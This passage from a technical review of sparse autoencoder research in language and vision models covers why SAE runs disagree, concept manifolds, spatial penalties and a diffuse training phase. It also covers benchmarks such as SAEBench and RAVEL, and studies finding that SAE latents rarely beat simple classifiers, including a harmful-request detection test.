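The result depends on the SAE's design. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same random seed for the whole public Gemma Scope collection, so agreement between those SAEs is weak evidence that their latents are universal.

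Many unshared latents had good descriptions, so they aren't simply noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. Shared latents still had better descriptions on average.

The runs may disagree because the language model has far more features than the SAE has latents, so each run finds a different selection of real features. If so, larger dictionaries should agree more, because each would cover more of the features. They agreed less, but this could be because their additional latents represent rarer features, which are harder to learn. Paulo and Belrose instead regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. They attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local minima.

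### Concepts that form curves

Some disagreement would remain even if training always found the lowest energy, because not every concept is a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts whose values lie along a curve or surface in activation space, called a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and other manifolds represent ages, temperatures and colours. Moving activations along such a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, smoothly changed the model's output probabilities, which is evidence that the model uses the shape.

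Suppose the inputs for such a concept are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and coefficients can't be negative. Four evenly spaced directions can reconstruct every point exactly, with an L1 of up to 1.41 for points halfway between two directions. With eight directions the highest L1 falls to 1.08, and with 16 it falls to 1.02. Each added latent can lower the penalty a little more, so the energy doesn't determine how many there should be. Rotating all the directions together leaves the average energy unchanged, so two runs could both reach the minimum without sharing a latent. Bhalla and colleagues likewise suggest that manifolds may explain why learned features differ between runs.

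They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the whole manifold. In shattering, different latents cover different stretches of it, with little overlap. In dilution, many redundant latents respond at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

The first test used an artificial mixture of 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs with 512 latents captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active. The manifolds shattered when fewer latents were active and became diluted when more were.

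On Llama 3.1 8B, they trained SAEs with L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. For each manifold, they selected latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold's variance the group explained. On average, the explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was much larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so these SAEs were in the diluted regime. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that responded to the final digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Neither kind alone shows that years form a continuous series.

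Their remedy is to look for groups of latents after training. They record each latent as sᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. Couplings are positive for a captured manifold and negative for a shattered one, so a group of latents with strong couplings of either sign may represent a single concept.

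The method recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. In a comparison of only nine latents, three from each of three known manifolds, the couplings grouped the latents much more clearly than the similarity of their decoder directions did. Bhalla and colleagues call the method an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings.

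### Inputs that depend on one another

The training loss is a sum over inputs, which amounts to assuming that the codes of different inputs are independent. This differs from the earlier assumption that the coefficients within one code are independent. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that assuming independence between inputs causes problems in vision models, which compute one activation vector for each patch of an image. Shuffling the patches doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't reward an SAE for explaining neighbouring patches in similar ways. A latent for grass may therefore be inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn, where other latents are active instead.

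Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the code of patch i into a smooth part sᵢ and a local part rᵢ. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

(μ/2)[κ Σᵢ‖rᵢ‖² + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²)].

The second sum covers pairs of neighbouring patches, weighted by wᵢⱼ, and favours similar smooth parts and contrasting local parts. The constant κ keeps the local parts from growing without limit, and μ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The encoder estimates a patch's smooth part from its neighbours alone, then uses the local part to represent what remains.

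Mencattini and colleagues compared this design with standard SAEs on synthetic data, in 300 settings for each of four sparsity methods. The design had a higher MCC in every comparison with TopK and BatchTopK, in 98.7% with JumpReLU and in 85.7% with ReLU. Its reconstruction was always better with JumpReLU and always worse with the other three methods. The synthetic data contained smooth and local components, which favours a model built around them, although the exact distribution was different.

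They also trained both kinds of SAE on activations from the vision model DINOv2. For each labelled class, such as grass, they compared the F1 score of the best latent with that of a linear classifier. With TopK, the best latents reached 57.5% of the classifier's score in the standard SAE and 65.4% in Spatial-SAE. A measure of how consistently the codes followed the regions of an image also rose, from 15.5 to 25.9, but this result is less informative because the added penalty rewards something similar. Spatial-SAE's reconstructions were worse mostly in fine detail, with the standard SAE's advantage in explained variance being 0.11 at the lowest spatial frequencies and 0.37 at the highest.

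Some of the improvement could come from letting the encoder see neighbouring patches. Mencattini and colleagues isolated the effect of the spatial penalty by training the same encoder with and without it on synthetic data. Adding the penalty raised F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points. This supports their explanation, but the penalty is specific to images. A text version would need a different account of how the codes of nearby tokens are related.

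### The diffuse phase

Absorption and tiling are errors that can lower the energy. Plascencia's experiment suggests that trained SAEs may not get close enough to the minimum for the errors found there to matter. The experiment followed Levine's proposed protocol for mapping when an SAE recovers nested features and when it merges them.

The data contained 256 features in 64 dimensions. Each feature that did not depend on another was active in 1 out of 32 inputs, with coefficients between 1 and 2. The experiment varied the share of features that were nested in pairs, the penalty strength λ and the number of latents. It used standard ReLU SAEs and the energy E with an L1 penalty. The features counted as recovered if each had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and two features counted as merged if some latent was close to a mixture of them.

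The 200 training runs, which covered ten of the 165 planned settings, produced no recoveries or merges. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the median similarity between a feature and its closest latent averaged only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. The codes had 10 to 28 times the true share of active units. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. Nesting made little difference, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. Doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 helped more, but still only 3.6% of the features had a matching latent.

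Longer training didn't help; in the setting with the best alignment, doubling the number of updates raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then switched from updates based on the whole dataset to the usual small batches, and ran all 165 settings with 20 random starts each. These 3,300 runs also produced no recoveries or merges, although a third of them had only 128 latents and so could not have recovered 256 features.

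The result shows that good reconstruction doesn't imply recovery of the true features, but it is weaker evidence about SAEs in general. All the runs used one random set of true features and an older SAE design without measures against dead latents. The largest λ was 0.01, although the theorem of Gribonval and colleagues would allow up to 0.25 for coefficients of this size, so a stronger penalty might have produced sparser codes. The density figures also count every activation above 10⁻⁸, including negligible ones.

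The result doesn't contradict the theorems either. With about eight features active in 64 dimensions, the overlaps between random directions typically add up to about 0.8, well above the limit of ¼. The two-feature proof concerns exact inference, but these SAEs used a single-pass encoder. Plascencia hasn't yet run exact inference on the same data, so the cause could be the encoder, the path training takes or the energy itself. Plascencia suggests trying Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs on this data, which would take little compute, to find out whether newer designs escape the diffuse phase.

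## Does a lower loss give more useful features?

Researchers want SAE latents that help them understand or control a language model. The training loss measures only reconstruction error and sparsity, so an SAE can reach a lower loss without its latents becoming more useful.

On synthetic data, SAEs with the same target sparsity and reconstruction score can differ widely in how many true features they recover. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Every SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.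 When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common, since a rare feature adds little to the average error.

The sparsity term is also limited, because L0 depends only on how often latents fire in total, not on how that firing is divided among them. Ten latents that each fire on 10% of tokens have the same average L0 as one that fires on 91% and nine that each fire on 1%. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, reported that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both develop latents that fire on a large share of tokens and often have no clear meaning. They added a penalty on the square of each latent's firing frequency, which is about eight times larger for the second group than for the first. The penalty removed most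 of the high-frequency latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. Interpretability, weighted by how often each latent fires, stayed the same or improved. The team presented this as a proof of concept, because some of the frequent latents might represent real, common features.

### How SAEBench measures usefulness

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled eight measures of SAE quality in *SAEBench*. They include how accurately the latents are described, absorption, the removal of dangerous biological knowledge, and how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. Much of the later work, including the evaluation of BeFOND, uses two of these tests.

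Sparse probing has four steps:

1. Collect texts with and without some property, such as positive and negative product reviews.
2. Encode the texts and average each latent's activation over the tokens of each text.
3. Choose the k latents whose averages differ most between the two groups.
4. Train a classifier on those k latents alone and measure its accuracy on new texts.

SAEBench contains 35 such tasks, which cover professions, reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Guessing scores about 0.5. On Gemma 2 2B, a classifier that uses a single raw activation from the model scores 0.65. Classifiers that use a single SAE latent score higher, but different SAEs score so similarly that a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 means little.

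RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether an SAE uses separate latents for different facts about the same thing. Researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a training procedure selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. After copying them, the researchers decode the result and let the language model continue. If the latents for a city's country are separate from those for its language, the model will place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

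The RAVEL score is the average of "cause", which is how often the intended fact changes, and "isolation", which is how often the other facts stay the same. Copying no latents would give almost perfect isolation but a cause score of zero, and copying all of them would do the reverse, so either would score about 0.5. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from about 0.5 to 0.87, the score a supervised method reached.

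### Whether the loss predicts the scores

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The SAEs that reconstructed best at a given sparsity did not reliably do best on the other tests. On Gemma 2 2B, at typical sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but came first on five of the eight measures, including RAVEL and sparse probing. Standard ReLU SAEs reconstructed worst, but those with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores of all.

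Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made latents easier to describe, but they increased absorption. For most designs, they also made it harder to remove an unwanted concept from a classifier by switching off a few latents, though Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on that test as they grew.

These rankings may not hold for other models. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs at removing unwanted concepts disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions only weakly.

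### Latents against simpler classifiers

SAEBench compares SAEs with each other, so a high score doesn't show that using an SAE is better than using none. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs help on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. It used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

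Kantamneni and colleagues built their SAE classifiers by fitting logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents that best separated the two classes. For the baselines, they applied five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, directly to the activations. They then selected the method that did best on validation data, applied it to new data, and measured whether adding SAE classifiers to the available methods improved the result.

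Giving the practitioner SAE classifiers as an extra option did not help. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance if its results on the validation data are better than its results on new data.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave classifiers no average benefit when training data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half the labels. They chose these conditions because SAEs seemed more likely to help there, since a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to go wrong.

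They also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One latent identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. This latent was specific to the English phrase, unlike the multilingual latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.

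Weak baselines had made SAEs look better. When classifiers used only the last token of each text, SAEs beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. That figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers could use every token, but fell to 8.7% once the baselines could too. Kantamneni and Engels say in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that this happened repeatedly, with early gains vanishing after they looked hard for a good alternative.

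### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose the practically important task of detecting whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the classifiers on requests from other sources with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

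A linear classifier on the raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar requests. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear classifier on the unfamiliar requests, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

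Using too few latents was only part of the problem. A linear classifier trained on the SAE's entire reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the raw activations when the test requests were familiar, but 0.048 lower when they were unfamiliar. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered for this task. Squared error weights information by how much variance it accounts for, so it can give little weight to a distinction the user cares about.

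The team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of this test. Its other reasons were absorption, similar negative results from other groups, and the small number of tasks on which SAEs had clearly beaten good alternatives.

### Interpretable latents from random models

If an SAE finds what a language model has learned, it should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They had another language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then scored each latent by how well its description predicted which words would activate it.

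In many settings, the SAE latents from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially for the larger models. Scores fell close to chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the scoring method does not give every SAE a high score.

A likely explanation is that text is already sparse before a model processes it. If the input to a layer is x = Φa, with a sparse code a, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

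Wx = (WΦ)a.

The code is the same and only the dictionary has changed, so an SAE can still find sparse structure. Real layers are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks with nonlinearities also preserved sparse structure and may have increased it.

The latents themselves differed between random and trained models. In random models, each latent tended to respond to one or a few tokens, such as "small" or "tasks", in both early and late layers. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, and some of these broader latents still had accurate descriptions. The result is therefore evidence against using average description scores as a test, but it does not suggest that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

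Korznikov and colleagues put the randomness in the SAE instead. They froze either the decoder or the encoder at its random starting values and trained the rest on Gemma 2 2B:

| Part frozen | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | Single-latent probing (BatchTopK) | RAVEL (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

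They conclude that current tests cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The table supports this conclusion for sparse probing. That test never uses the decoder, so random decoder directions do not lower the score, and even a random encoder scored only 0.05 lower. RAVEL is a better test than their conclusion suggests. After subtracting 0.5 from each score, the SAEs with a frozen part kept only about a third to three fifths of the trained SAE's score.

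The closest match to a fully trained SAE came from a looser version that let each decoder column move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. This version scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, and did as well or better on RAVEL. But under this limit a column can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting one, so these SAEs could still learn a good deal.

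### Whether these are the right tests

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results concern the wrong kind of task. In detection, a researcher names a concept in advance and looks for it. Steering also starts with a known concept, and means changing a model's activations so that its output shows that concept. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that simple methods such as prompting beat SAEs at both tasks. In discovery, the researcher is looking for concepts that are not known in advance, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people click on it. Researchers cannot train a linear classifier for a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

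This distinction fits the published results well, although Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them. It also sets a lower standard for SAEs than the one many people hoped they would meet, which was to give a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts. Such a list should help with detection too, but a method can suggest good hypotheses without coming close to it, as clustering algorithms routinely do. A comment on the DeepMind report groups SAEs with these algorithms.

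Another objection is that the baselines had labelled examples of the concept being tested. A linear classifier fitted to clean labels is close to ideal for finding one direction, whereas an SAE learns without labels and loses some information in reconstruction. However, the SAE classifiers used the same labels to choose and weight their latents, and they had no advantage even when labels were scarce.

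Sam Marks, a co-author of SAEBench, doubts that probing tests the quality of an SAE at all, because even a perfect decomposition might not produce classifiers that generalise much better. He thinks the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not specifically a claim about SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the true features might give only a mild advantage. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever its cause. Both points seem right. The results are good evidence about whether to use an SAE for this job, but weaker evidence about whether its latents match the model's features.

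Others blame current training methods. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failures on unfamiliar data to learned encoders and dictionaries, not to sparse coding. On Pythia-70M, codes computed separately for each input were the only unsupervised ones that beat raw activations at probing. BeFOND's higher scores on RAVEL also suggest that training matters. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones were not significantly better for classification, even though the loss had improved over that period.

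### Where SAEs have helped

The best-documented use is finding faults in data. The DeepMind team noticed that one of the latents best at separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this before running its comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear classifier too.

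Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences and often differed from the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. Three language models then labelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from CoLA's in 25% of cases. Logistic regression had also flagged such errors, so finding them did not require an SAE. But the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than the classifiers trained on the faulty labels. This is an advantage of learning without labels, though it was shown on only one dataset.

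Peng and colleagues point to two examples of discovery. Movva and colleagues used SAEs to find concepts that predict engagement with news headlines and partisanship in speeches to the US Congress. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs but predict a later layer's activations, to trace the concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or writes a rhyming poem. A classifier for a known concept cannot be used for this kind of discovery. It is less clear whether SAEs work better than other exploratory methods, and a method that uses only a model's text output would need far fewer resources.

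Marks sees most of the value of SAEs in cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolate it. Marks and colleagues had a classifier meant to identify professions from biographies, but it had also learned to rely on gender. They corrected it by inspecting latents and switching off those related to gender, even though gender and profession were perfectly correlated in their data. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Similarly, in an auditing exercise, searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to SAEs.

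### SAEs in 2026

The DeepMind team kept SAEs as one tool among several and turned to other questions, such as how training changes a model and how to interpret models that reason at length. Work on SAEs continued elsewhere. BeFOND, published in October 2026, came from researchers at the Astera Institute, UC Berkeley, University College London, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and Goodfire AI, an interpretability company. The machine-learning conference ICML included the paper by Peng and colleagues in its 2026 proceedings. These papers are evidence that research on SAEs is active, but they don't show that developers rely on SAEs when they evaluate new models.

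### An outside check for language models

In vision, researchers could test the model against recordings of simple cells. Ringach did so and found too few blob-like shapes among the learned functions. Researchers can record every neuron in a language model exactly, but they have no comparable record of its features to check the learned ones against.

Models trained on board games come closest to supplying one, since the rules and the position determine many of the facts a good player must track. In an earlier study of chess, which Heap and colleagues cite, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones, so this test distinguishes the two where description scores do not. Its weakness is that an SAE could miss a useful chess concept simply because the concept is common and therefore not sparse.

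To test SAEs on language models, researchers could train a model to have a known peculiarity, such as a hidden objective, and ask a second team to find it with and without an SAE. They could also use latents to predict behaviour. For example, one reader of the DeepMind report suggested predicting from only part of a prompt whether the model will refuse the request. In both tests, researchers would need to establish the right answer before anyone looks at the latents. The result would be convincing if SAEs trained on the real model succeeded where SAEs trained on a model with random weights failed, and if they beat the best method that uses no SAE.
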